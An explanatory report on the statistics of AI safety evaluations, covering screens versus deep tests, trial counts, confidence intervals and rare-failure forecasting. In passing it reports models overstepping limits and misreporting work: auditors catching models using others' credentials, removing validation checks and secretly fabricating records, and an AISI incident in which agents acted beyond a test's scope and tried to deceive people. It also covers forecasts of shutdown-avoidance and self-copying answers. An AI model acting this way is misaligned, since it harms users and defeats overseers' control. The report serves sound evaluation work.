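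In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model by hand and change their approach as they learn. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that the time outside evaluators get before release ranges from none to more than 20 business days. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the evaluation organisation Apollo and AISI each had less than a week. More time lets evaluators build their own tests, debug them and run them again, which makes them less likely to miss a dangerous ability.

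Experts can find failures that nobody thought to write a test for, but they can't easily estimate how common those failures are or repeat an improvised session exactly on the next checkpoint. They also disagree with each other. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) cites a study in which three psychiatrists rated 360 replies from four models and agreed poorly, because some prioritized safety and others prioritized engagement or cultural context. The verdict on a checkpoint may therefore depend on which expert reviews it.

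In a human uplift study, one group attempts a dangerous task, or a safe stand-in for it, with the model, another group attempts it with ordinary tools, and researchers compare how well they do. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define harmful capability uplift as the increase in a person's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools allow. Recruiting people and running the tasks can take months, particularly if the work happens in a laboratory.

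Only this last method directly measures how much a model adds to what real people can do. Vaccaro and colleagues argue for making it standard practice, but their position paper doesn't report a trial. An uplift study is too slow to keep up with a training run, and its result may not carry over to more skilled users or a later model. It is sensible to also run the cheaper tests on the model used in the study. If the study finds no uplift, the model's scores on those tests become a reference point for later checkpoints.

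Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests treating any safety evaluation as an experiment and asking what it measured and which claims the results support. A question set can support the claim that a model knows more chemistry than its predecessor, but the claim that the model would not help a novice requires far more evidence.

### When a cheap result calls for an expensive test

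Under Measure 1.2 of the EU Code, lighter-touch evaluations do not have to meet the standards of Appendix 3. A worrying result, a serious incident or monitoring after release can lead to a fuller assessment. The measure does not set a score that requires a fuller assessment, so a developer should write one down before seeing the results.

A full assessment must meet all the requirements of Appendix 3. The evaluators need relevant expertise, for which the Code suggests a PhD, a published evaluation method or three years' experience in the field. They also need enough computing power to repeat tests, and engineers who can spot software bugs and refusals that artificially lower the scores. The Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods. Outside evaluators must also take part, unless the developer has searched early and found nobody qualified, or the model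 is no riskier than one already found acceptable. Light benchmarks can help show that a model meets this second exception, and so help excuse the developer from outside evaluation.

OpenAI's framework divides testing into scalable evaluations and deep dives. Scalable evaluations are automated, and each has an "indicative threshold", a result set in advance that suggests the model may have reached a capability threshold. OpenAI runs them on every covered model before deployment. Deep dives include expert red-teaming, laboratory studies and third-party assessments. After reviewing the automated results, the Safety Advisory Group can decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold or ask for a deep dive.

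At OpenAI, if the automated scores stay below their indicative thresholds, the group may recommend no further action. Under the Code, passing a screen in the middle of training postpones the full assessment, but the developer must still complete one before the model goes on the market. OpenAI's approach therefore relies more heavily on the quality of its automated tests. Its framework partly makes up for this with periodic deep dives that check whether those tests still work.

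A screen is easiest to trust if it is a simplified version of the full test. Suppose the full task has eight steps and the screen leaves out the two most awkward to simulate. A model that can't finish the screen can't finish the full task either, provided elicitation is equally strong in both. Some models will pass the screen and fail the full task, and testing them fully costs money but is safe. A quiz on related facts is less reliable as a screen because a model could fail the quiz and still be able to complete the task.

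Charnock and colleagues apply the same idea of escalation to the access given to outside evaluators. For a minor update, they think it may be enough to let evaluators query the model and read its answers. For a large jump in capability, they recommend partial access to the model's internals and substantial information about how the developer built it. They reserve full access, including fine-tuning, for cases such as a step-change in ability or a release decision that depends on the evaluation. They acknowledge the risk of leaks and the demands on the developer's staff, but think safeguards from other industries can probably address both.

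Deeper tests take longer, so a developer who uses them must also act earlier. In the hypothetical example, scores rise by 2 points a week, so if a deep test takes four weeks instead of one, the developer must set the early-warning level 6 points lower.

### Risk areas, model versions and individual steps

An average over several risk areas can hide a large increase in one of them. If the invented developer's model scores 30% in each of five areas and then doubles its score in one, the average rises only from 30% to 36%. The areas covered also vary between schemes. The EU Code specifies four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's 2025 framework does not track harmful manipulation. A set of tests that is complete under one scheme can therefore be incomplete under the other.

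The developer also has to choose which version of the model to test. Testing a version that rarely refuses shows what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards, and OpenAI's framework requires such a version for its capability evaluations. To learn how well the safeguards hold, the developer has to test the version customers will use. Neither test can replace the other, so the Code calls for access to the least restricted version where appropriate and for separate attacks on the safeguards.

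Counting refusals is a poor way to judge the customer version. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score perfectly but leave a person in crisis without help, an example Kumari takes from Anthropic. Anthropic recommends measuring needless refusals as well as harmful answers.

Testing a model without its safeguards has dangers too. After incidents of its own, Anthropic strengthened its test environments and temporarily stopped many evaluations that gave models internet access, according to Ryan. Pausing those evaluations is a sensible precaution, but tests without internet access may underestimate what a model could do with it in real use.

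Grading every step of a long task exposes misconduct that a good final result would hide, but it also gives the grader more chances to raise a false alarm. If an automated judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, independently of one another, it will flag at least one action in 87% of 200-action tasks with no misconduct. A developer can keep the number of alarms manageable by always examining the riskiest actions, such as deleting files or using credentials, and checking every step only in a random sample of tasks.

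### Single prompts and whole conversations

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) is the best-known recent criticism of single-prompt testing. Anthropic mainly argues that people extract harmful information gradually, so a model that "handles the first message well may respond inappropriately by the fifth". Kumari describes Anthropic's example of a user who presents a romance scam as a way to help a recently widowed relative find a well-off partner. Each question could pass as harmless on its own, but the whole conversation reveals a plan to target vulnerable people.

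Scripted messages stay the same whatever the model answers, so Anthropic has a second model play the user and respond to what the tested model wrote. The conversation fails if any reply in it is inappropriate.

The post bases its recommendations on experience, so evidence of the problem's size has to come from other work. Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested 15 closed models and found that they ranked differently under single-prompt attacks than under multi-turn attacks. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* reviews studies with more mixed results. In one, models became more likely to acknowledge a suicide risk after several disclosures, but 14% of responses still encouraged the user to keep chatting. Longer conversations can therefore improve one aspect of a model's behaviour while exposing a fault in another.

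*CompanionSafe* (2026), a test of AI companions, has a useful design for studying conversation length. It generates 1,300 conversations at each of four lengths (one, three, five and seven turns), and a judge records which reply was unsafe. The tested model receives only its character description, the conversation so far and a fixed cue to respond, not the weakness the simulated user is probing.

Failure rates for conversations of different lengths need careful comparison, because longer conversations have more replies that can fail. If each reply has an independent 2% chance of being unsafe, 2% of one-turn conversations and 13% of seven-turn conversations will fail, even though the model is no more likely to fail on the seventh turn than on the first. Only a rise beyond that baseline suggests that gradual pressure is making the model more likely to fail. The higher figure is still the relevant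 one for the customer, since real conversations have many turns.

Single prompts remain useful for screening because they take few resources to run and are easy to repeat. The table of contents of one Anthropic system card lists single-turn, ambiguous-context and multi-turn tests under separate headings. Reporting them separately is better than combining them into one score, where thousands of easy single prompts could outweigh a few hundred difficult conversations.

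### Three sources of evidence about alignment

Testing more thoroughly does not help much if all the evidence comes from one kind of test. In its post on measuring alignment, OpenAI describes how it combines fixed tests, observation of models in use and adversarial auditing by AI agents.

The fixed tests cover failures that OpenAI already knows about, such as attacking infrastructure outside the assigned task, hiding obstacles from the user or carrying out unauthorised requests from other agents. Because the tasks stay the same, the tests are good for comparing models. They can't reveal kinds of failure that nobody has identified or establish that a model would make the same decision in real use. A scenario that seemed realistic to one generation of models may also look artificial to the next.

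Observation during training and internal use covers a much wider range of situations. What it finds depends on which tasks people happen to give the model and on what the monitors can detect. Models are hard to compare this way because users and tasks change, and a rare failure may take a long time to appear. Safeguards that block an action also prevent observers from seeing what the model would have done next. OpenAI adds that its internal use reflects how its researchers work, so the findings may not hold for customers.

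For the third kind of evidence, OpenAI gives auditing agents a large amount of computing power to look for misbehaviour. The auditors change a task, watch the response and adapt their next attempt. They have caught models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked them, and making up replacement records without telling the user. A test of outcomes alone might have missed the made-up records, because the work can still look finished.

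An auditor's findings can't show how often a failure happens in ordinary use, because the auditor shaped the situation to produce it. A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret, since the auditor may not have been skilled enough to find the failures. OpenAI partly addresses these problems by confirming the findings and turning them into fixed tests.

Fixed tests take little enough computing power to run on every checkpoint, and observation during training can run continuously. Auditing takes enough computing power that most developers would save it for a few important checkpoints. When an audit produces a new fixed test, developers can run it on older saved checkpoints to see when the behaviour it tests for began.

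### What a screen saves, and how it can fail

The invented developer has 28 reinforcement learning checkpoints. If a deep test costs $500,000, running one at every checkpoint would cost $14 million. If each test took the 20 business days that the EU Code mentions, 14 would be under way at once, and the developer might not have enough specialists to run them even if it had the money.

Now suppose the developer runs a $5,000 screen at every checkpoint and a deep test only when the screen raises an alarm. The 28 screens cost $140,000. If nothing is wrong and 5% of screens give a false alarm, the developer should expect 1.4 unnecessary deep tests, costing $700,000. The total is $840,000, or 6% of the cost of running a deep test at every checkpoint.

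This is an average. If the false alarms are independent, there is a 24% chance of none and about a 5% chance of four or more, which would bring the total cost to at least $2.14 million. Because most of the expected cost comes from false alarms, cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 2.5% would save $350,000 on average, enough to justify spending up to $12,500 more on each screen.

All of this assumes that the screen can detect a dangerous model. Suppose the cybersecurity threshold is 60%, as in the earlier calculation, and the early-warning level is about 51%. With strong elicitation, the model would score 45% when reinforcement learning begins and 61% when it ends eight weeks later, passing the early-warning level soon after the third week. But the screen uses a simple prompt and few tools, so its scores are 20 points too low. They rise from 25% to 41% and stay well below the early-warning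 level.

Running the screen more often doesn't help, because every screen uses the same weak prompt and tools and so misses the same problem. About 17 checkpoints come after the model passes the early-warning level. If each screen had an independent 50% chance of missing the problem, all 17 would miss it only once in about 131,000 runs. Because the screens share the same weaknesses, they all miss it, and the developer keeps getting reassuring results even after the model crosses the threshold.

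One deep test in the first week would reveal the gap. The model would score 27% on the screen and 47% on the deep test, and the developer could lower the screen's alarm level by the same 20 points, from 51% to 31%. The gap may change as the model learns to use its tools, so the developer should repeat the comparison halfway through and at the end.

| Plan | Expected cost if nothing is wrong | When the under-elicited model raises an alarm |
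|---|---|---|
| Deep test at all 28 checkpoints | $14 million | About week 3 |
| $5,000 screen, deep test only after an alarm | $840,000 | Never, except by a lucky false alarm |
| The same screen, plus deep tests in week 1, halfway and at the end | About $2.3 million | About week 3, with the corrected alarm level |
| $20,000 screen with strong elicitation, deep test only after an alarm | $1.26 million | About week 3, if the better elicitation closes the gap |

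The last plan costs about $1 million less than the one with three fixed deep tests, but its success depends on an assumption that nothing in the plan tests. A new scaffold or prompting method could reopen the gap, and the screen's scores would not show it. The fixed deep tests measure the gap directly, at least to the extent that their own elicitation brings out the model's capabilities.

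## Deciding how many trials to run

A test with strong elicitation can still miss a failure if the developer runs too few trials. The number needed depends on how rare a failure the developer wants to catch and how much the trials differ. Thirty runs of one scenario usually provide much less information than one run each of thirty scenarios.

### The chance of seeing at least one failure

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* in each trial and the trials are independent. The model passes one trial with probability 1 − *p* and all *n* trials with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The developer therefore sees at least one failure with probability

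1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a failure happens once in 100 trials on average, 100 trials have a 63% chance of revealing it. For a 95% chance, the developer needs enough trials to bring the probability of seeing no failures down to 5%. If *p* is the probability of failure on each trial and *n* is the number of trials, solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up.

| Failure rate | Trials for an 80% chance | Trials for a 95% chance | Trials for a 99% chance |
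|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 161 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 1,609 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 16,094 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 0.001% | 160,943 | 299,572 | 460,515 |

A failure that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many trials to detect, but raising the chance of seeing at least one failure from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more. The last row is for the invented developer's rare behaviour, which would occur ten times a day after release. Few tests come close to the number of trials in that row. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

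The table's figures also hold only if the grader catches every failure. If it misses half of them, a 1% failure rate looks like 0.5%, and the developer needs 598 trials instead of 299. False alarms matter less here, since a person can check the few trials the grader flags.

### What a clean result rules out

A developer who has already run *n* trials without a failure can use the same equation in reverse. A failure rate of *p* would produce *n* clean trials with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the developer can reasonably reject any rate for which this probability is below 5%. The highest rate not rejected satisfies *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so this rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is slightly too cautious for very small tests. After ten clean trials, for example, it gives 30%, while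 the exact answer is 26%.

If the hypothetical developer runs 1,000 sessions without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures a day at one million sessions a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. Lowering the upper bound to ten failures a day would take 300,000 sessions without a failure, and lowering it to one would take three million. For failures that rare, developers have to extrapolate from other measurements.

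Some software gives 3.7/*n* instead of 3/*n* because it computes a two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5% at each end instead of 5% at one end. Either figure is fine if the developer states which one it uses.

The bound applies only to sessions like those in the test. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research says it is hard to learn much from results beyond the specific settings tested. More trials in the same settings don't make that easier.

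### Intervals for small counts

Tests of long tasks often have very few trials. The Last Ones is a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model was the first to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model finished in 6 of 10.

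A 95% confidence interval shows how uncertain such a result is. For 3 out of 10, the exact interval runs from about 7% to 65%. If the true success rate were 7%, the probability of three or more successes would be about 2.5%. If it were 65%, three or fewer would be equally unlikely. For 6 out of 10, the interval is 26% to 88%. The two intervals overlap from 26% to 65%, so these counts are weak evidence that the newer checkpoint is better, though comparing the checkpoints needs its own statistical test. On a second range, Cooling Tower, the newer checkpoint finished in 3 of 10 attempts and the older one had never finished, which is some further evidence of improvement.

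Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can do something but much too few to show that it can't, because the true success rate could still be 26% even if all ten failed.

AISI ran few attempts because each could use up to 100 million tokens (pieces of text that a model reads or writes). It could have used the same total on 100 attempts of 10 million tokens each and obtained a much narrower interval. But models kept making progress up to the full limit, so the shorter attempts would have underestimated the success rate. Recording how far each attempt got is a better way to learn more from ten attempts. The older Mythos Preview checkpoint completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

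The method of computing an interval matters for counts this small. The usual textbook interval is the observed rate *r* plus or minus 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*). With no failures, both *r* and the width of the interval are zero, as if the developer had proved that the model never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested the formula on simulated evaluations with known true rates. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer. They recommend the Wilson interval, which gives 11% to 60% for 3 out of 10, or a simple Bayesian one. They consider the exact interval too wide, but the extra width is acceptable for a safety decision because the exact interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time.

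The textbook formula for confidence intervals is inadequate for rare failures, even with the thousands of questions that Bowyer and colleagues consider enough. Its accuracy depends more on the number of failures than on the number of trials. With 2 failures in 10,000 trials, the formula gives an upper limit of 0.048%, while the exact interval goes up to 0.072%.

### Why repeats of one scenario count for less

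*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. The average score is then uncertain both because the test could have contained other questions and because the model could have answered the same questions differently. Repeating each question reduces only the uncertainty from the model's answers. In Miller's worked example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across questions. Compared with asking each question once, asking it twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, asking it four times cuts it by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

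Counting every repeat as a separate observation makes a result look too precise. Miller corrects for this with clustered standard errors, which account for the fact that results from the same group tend to be similar. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was about three times the ordinary one. On another reading test, RACE-H, it was only 10% larger. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, adds that the same model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

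For planning, survey statisticians use a simpler formula called the design effect. Let *m* be the number of trials per scenario and ρ the correlation between trials of the same scenario. The variance is then larger than it would be with the same number of independent trials by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

If ρ, the correlation between repeats of the same scenario, is 0, the trials are effectively independent. If it is 1, every repeat of a scenario has the same outcome. With 100 scenarios, 30 repeats of each and ρ = 0.5, the correlation reduces the effective number of trials by a factor of 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5. The 3,000 trials then give about as much information as 3,000/15.5, or about 194, independent ones.

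An example shows why the 3,000 trials count as only about 194 independent ones. Suppose the model can fail in only 2% of scenarios, and fails half the time in those. Its overall failure rate is then 1%, and ρ is almost exactly 0.5. A random selection of 100 scenarios has a 13% chance of including none of the vulnerable ones, in which case no amount of repetition will reveal the failure. Similarly, 194 independent trials would miss a 1% failure 14% of the time, while 3,000 independent trials would almost never miss it. The match is less close when failures follow a different pattern, so the effective number is only a planning guide.

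The next table applies this to the invented developer. It assumes that ρ is 0.5 and that every trial is clean.

| Scenarios | Repeats of each | Total trials | Worth in independent trials | Failures a day still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 30,000 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 133 | 22,500 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 182 | 16,500 |
| 100 | 30 | 3,000 | 194 | 15,500 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
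| 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |

Running each scenario 30 times instead of 10 triples the number of trials but barely changes the bound. Even with unlimited repeats, 100 scenarios would provide no more information than 200 independent trials.

### Where the correlation comes from

A developer can't calculate ρ from a test with no failures, because the results don't vary, so it has to use earlier tests. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran most of their agents 64 times on each question. On GAIA, a set of tasks for general-purpose assistants, they measured correlations from 0.30 to 0.77, so 0.5 is a reasonable starting value. That value may not hold for misbehaviour, since they measured correct answers and used models from 2025. On the hardest GAIA questions, the correlation was 0.30 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for GPT-5, so a developer should measure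 it again for each new model.

The basic standard error formula in their paper divides by the total number of trials, which is the mistake Miller warns about. Their later formula, which separates the variation between tasks from the variation between repeats, is the one to use.

Rewording a scenario adds less information than writing a new one. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied school mathematics problems made by changing the names and numbers in templates. Variants of the same template had a correlation of about 0.74, so ten variants of each of ten templates were worth about 13 independent problems. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 percentage points with 100 templates and 9.2 with ten. With ten templates, an ordinary 95% interval contained the true score only 51% of the time. A developer who has a language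 model write 100 versions of one scenario should expect the results to be similarly correlated.

Other groupings matter much less. For programming tasks from the same code repository, Qiu found a correlation of only about 0.04. In most of the designs tried, Qiu could use the results of ten earlier systems to predict, within about 3%, how much a typical new system's score would vary. Individual systems differed a good deal from the typical one, but a developer with results from its previous model can still make a much better estimate than 0.5.

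### When to add scenarios and when to add repeats

For a fixed number of trials, running new scenarios gives a better estimate of the average failure rate than repeating the same ones. Mustahsan and colleagues compare two ways of dividing 400 trials when variation between tasks is five times the variation between repeats. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks 40 times each.

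But a new scenario takes staff time, while a repeat takes only computing power. Suppose that a scenario costs $200 to write and check, and that a trial costs $2. A standard result from survey sampling puts the best number of repeats at

√((cost of a scenario / cost of a trial) × (1 − ρ)/ρ),

which is 10 when ρ is 0.5. A budget of $22,000 then covers 100 scenarios with ten repeats each, worth 182 independent trials. The same money would cover 108 scenarios with one trial each, worth 108, or 84 scenarios with 30 repeats each, worth 163. If the developer reuses the scenarios at all 28 reinforcement learning checkpoints, the writing cost per use falls to about $7, and the best number of repeats falls to about two. More of the budget should then go into writing scenarios, provided that they stay realistic and the model doesn't learn to recognise them.

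Repeats are the better choice when the developer cares only about a fixed list of scenarios. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, provides terms for this. As Executive Gov explains, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on a broader population of similar ones. If a developer wants to know how often a model fails on the 100 scenarios in its own test, 30 repeats of each count in full. They count for less if it wants to draw conclusions about customers.

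Repeats are also useful after a failure has been found and repaired. Running the same scenario another 299 times gives a 95% chance of catching a failure that still occurs 1% of the time. Repeats also help when there are no more scenarios to run. AISI had only two cyber ranges in the spring of 2026, so it could narrow the interval for each range only by making more attempts, and that interval describes success only on that one simulated network. AISI also had a separate set of shorter cyber tasks, but only six of them would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so more runs of those six would have added almost nothing. AISI computes its error bands for this set by repeatedly resampling both the tasks and the runs, so the bands reflect the uncertainty from each.

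Lowering the temperature is not a substitute for running repeated trials. Miller advises against it because it changes the behaviour being tested. At a lower temperature, the test could miss a failure that appears in 1% of replies at the temperature customers use.

### Ten runs out of 122

In the summer of 2026, AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 10 runs in which an agent acted outside the scope of the test, including some in which it tried to deceive people unconnected to the test. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. Ten out of 122 is 8.2%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 4.0% to 14.6%.

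That interval is calculated correctly but is of little use, because it averages over models that behaved very differently. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs, a rate of 21% with an interval of 10% to 36%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of its 35 runs, a rate of 3% with an interval of 0.1% to 15%. The other five models took no such actions in 44 runs between them, but that is too few runs to rule out the behavior in any one of them.

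Even the separate intervals are probably too narrow, because the runs were not independent. One agent left behind accounts and other material that later agents found and used. AISI catalogued 19 actions, but describes them as a few connected behaviours and traces most to one sustained effort by a single agent. So 19 is the wrong count to use in any formula, and ten may also be too high.

The rate also comes from unusual conditions. AISI had opened internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, and some runs had a faulty task description that made the challenge look impossible to solve legitimately. OpenAI notes that nobody had told the agents explicitly how they could use the internet. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The result is a poor guide to how often customers would see the behaviour, though it is good evidence that the behaviour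 can happen.

### Repeated attempts and capability thresholds

A person who wants a model to do something harmful can try repeatedly, so even a success rate that looks negligible in a report can be enough. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the same formula as before gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts.

How much persistence helps depends on how the successes are distributed across tasks. If the model succeeds 1% of the time at every task, 100 attempts at each will complete 63% of the tasks. If it succeeds half the time at one task in 50 and never at the others, its average is also 1%, but 100 attempts at each will complete only 2% of the tasks. The developer therefore has to calculate the chance of success within *k* attempts for each task before averaging. Researchers call this figure pass@*k*, and measuring it is another reason to run repeats.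 Its uncertainty is harder to calculate. Qiu's intervals, widened using the design effect, worked well for single attempts, but for 16 attempts on problems from ten templates they contained the true value only 76% of the time.

A capability threshold for misuse should be based on the chance of at least one success in the number of attempts an attacker could realistically make. The developer should fix that number and the computing budget for each attempt before seeing any results. The success rate per attempt is a better measure only when a failed attempt has serious consequences for the attacker, such as alerting the defenders. AISI's ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so its results provide little evidence about that case.

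A model can fall below a threshold on its success rate per attempt but pass it on its chance of succeeding at least once in several attempts. AISI tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete with an 80% success rate, which is useful for following a trend. A model that completes a task in 30% of attempts is far below that rate, but it has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. Even if its true success rate were 6.7%, the lower end of the confidence interval for 3 successes in 10 attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once would exceed 80% with 24 attempts.

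The threshold calculation should also use the upper end of the interval. If a model fails all *n* attempts in a test, an attacker with *n* attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once if the true success rate were at that upper bound. To keep that chance below 10%, the developer needs about 28 trials without a success for every attempt the attacker can make. For an attacker with 100 attempts, that means more than 2,800 such trials, which must be independent and elicit the model's capabilities at least as well as the attacker would.

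## Estimating failures too rare for a test to show

Suppose the invented developer's model has a failure that occurs in one session out of ten million. Customers run 30 million sessions in the first 30 days, so the developer should expect about three of these failures, with a 95% chance of at least one. A test of 10,000 trials has a 0.1% chance of showing even one. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate that low would take 30 million clean trials, which would cost $60 million at $2 each.

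A developer can't estimate such rare failures just by running more trials of the same kind. It has to learn more from each trial than whether the model passed or failed, or choose the trials better.

### How close each query comes to failing

A model that refuses a request may still have had a small chance of answering it. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. A model can refuse two queries in a test even though one has an elicitation probability of one in a hundred and the other one in a billion, and the researchers' forecast uses that difference.

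1. Draw a sample of queries from the same source as the queries expected after release, and measure the elicitation probability *p* of each. The developer can run a query many times and count. If the behaviour is one exact sentence, it can calculate *p* in a single pass from the probabilities that the model assigns to each piece of text, but this misses every other wording of the same answer.
2. Rank the queries. In a sample of 1,000, the highest *p* is roughly the level that one query in 1,000 reaches, and the tenth highest is roughly the level that one in 100 reaches.
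3. Convert each *p* to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*). Probabilities stop at 1, while this score can keep rising.
4. Plot the logarithm of *S*, the share of queries that score above ψ, against ψ. Extreme value theory, the statistics of very large and very small values, predicts that for many distributions the top end of this plot is close to a straight line, ln *S* = *a*ψ + *b*. Fit the line to the ten highest scores.
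5. To forecast the riskiest of *n* queries, set *S* to 1/*n*. The line gives ψ = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*, which converts back to *p* = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

The riskiest query matters most if people can find it and repeat it. A developer also wants to know the chance of at least one failure when each query runs once, which Jones and colleagues call aggregate risk. Aggregate risk can be high even when no single query is dangerous, because small chances add up over many queries.

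### How well the forecasts did

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. For misuse, they had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used samples of 900 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

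Across all sample sizes the share was 72%, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time, which is worse for safety.

They also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose multiple-choice answers that involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere, under 100,000 sets of standing instructions. The average error was 5 percentage points. It rose to 14 points when no instructions in the sample made the bad answer more likely than not, the case where a developer needs a forecast. The researchers concede that multiple-choice answers may not match what a model does in open-ended use.

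None of these forecasts went beyond 1,000 times the sample size, because the researchers had to run the larger set to check them. Forecasting from 1,000 test queries to the hypothetical developer's first 30 million sessions would mean going to 30,000 times the sample size.

### A worked extrapolation

Suppose the developer measures 1,000 queries and treats each session as one query. The line through the top scores puts the one-in-100 query at *p* = 0.01%, or 10^−4, and the one-in-1,000 query at 0.1%, or 10^−3. Because the line is straight in ψ, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here three quarters. Extending the line gives 10^−2.25, or 0.56%, for the one-in-10,000 query and 10^−1.69, or 2.1%, for the one-in-100,000 query.

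The slope of that line comes from only ten points. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) notes that such estimates use a much smaller effective sample than the full data set. Even if the tail is straight, the standard error of a slope from ten points is about 1/√10 of the slope, or roughly a third. In the table, the one-in-100 value is fixed and ψ rises a third more slowly or more quickly.

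| Queries | Slower rise | Fitted line | Faster rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (the test) | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.19% |
| 10,000 | 0.19% | 0.56% | 1.4% |
| 100,000 | 0.56% | 2.1% | 5.4% |
| 1 million (one day) | 1.4% | 5.4% | 14% |
| 30 million (30 days) | 4.0% | 15% | 32% |

The range grows from about 0.14 percentage points at the size of the test to 28 points at 30 days. The uncertainty about timing is even worse. On the fitted line, the first query with a 10% chance of failure should arrive after about a week, compared with ten hours for the faster rise and more than four and a half years for the slower one. These limits are only one standard error either way, so the true values could easily lie outside them.

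The forecast is still useful because it predicts failures that a pass-or-fail test of 1,000 sessions would almost certainly have missed. On the fitted line, the riskiest 1% of queries would together cause about five failures a day, and more than half of those would come from queries rarer than one in 1,000.

### Real prompts and missing kinds of query

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the same forecast on real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They counted a reply as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open models they tested, the largest of which had 32 billion parameters.

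They trace the error to several causes. Random noise in the top scores usually pushes the forecast up, and a bend in the line assumed to be straight can push it either way. A rare kind of query that is missing from the sample pushes it down, and the measured scores may show no sign of the problem. Suppose one query in 50,000 is of a kind that the invented developer's model fails half the time. A sample of 1,000 has a 98% chance of containing none of these queries, but customers will send about 20 on the first day.

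*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) did better on an easier problem. It combines extreme value theory with a more efficient way of measuring the probability that each query causes a failure, and reports that this can model risk on unseen queries. It used 309 harmful requests, each reworded 25 ways, and based its forecast on a random 30% of the data. If that 30% was drawn from individual wordings, nearly every request had some version in the sample, so the experiment couldn't test what happens when a whole kind of request is missing.

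### Making the failure common in the test

Importance sampling avoids extrapolation. The developer draws test queries from an altered distribution *q*, in which failures are common, and corrects for this by weighting each failure on a query *x* by *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), where *p*(*x*) is here the probability of drawing that query in real use. The sum of these weights divided by the total number of test queries is an unbiased estimate of the real failure rate.

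Suppose the invented model's failures occur when an agent comes across another person's credentials, and that one session in 10,000 includes such an encounter. An ordinary test of 10,000 sessions would contain about one. The developer instead includes credentials in half of the 10,000 test sessions, and corrects for this by giving each of those sessions a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. If 20 of them fail, the estimated failure rate is 20 × 0.0002/10,000, or four in ten million. The 95% interval is roughly two to six in ten million, which is very precise for a test of this size.

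That precision applies only to the danger the developer thought of. The other 5,000 sessions were ordinary, and even if none of them failed, the true failure rate for ordinary sessions could still be as high as 0.06%, or 600 failures a day.

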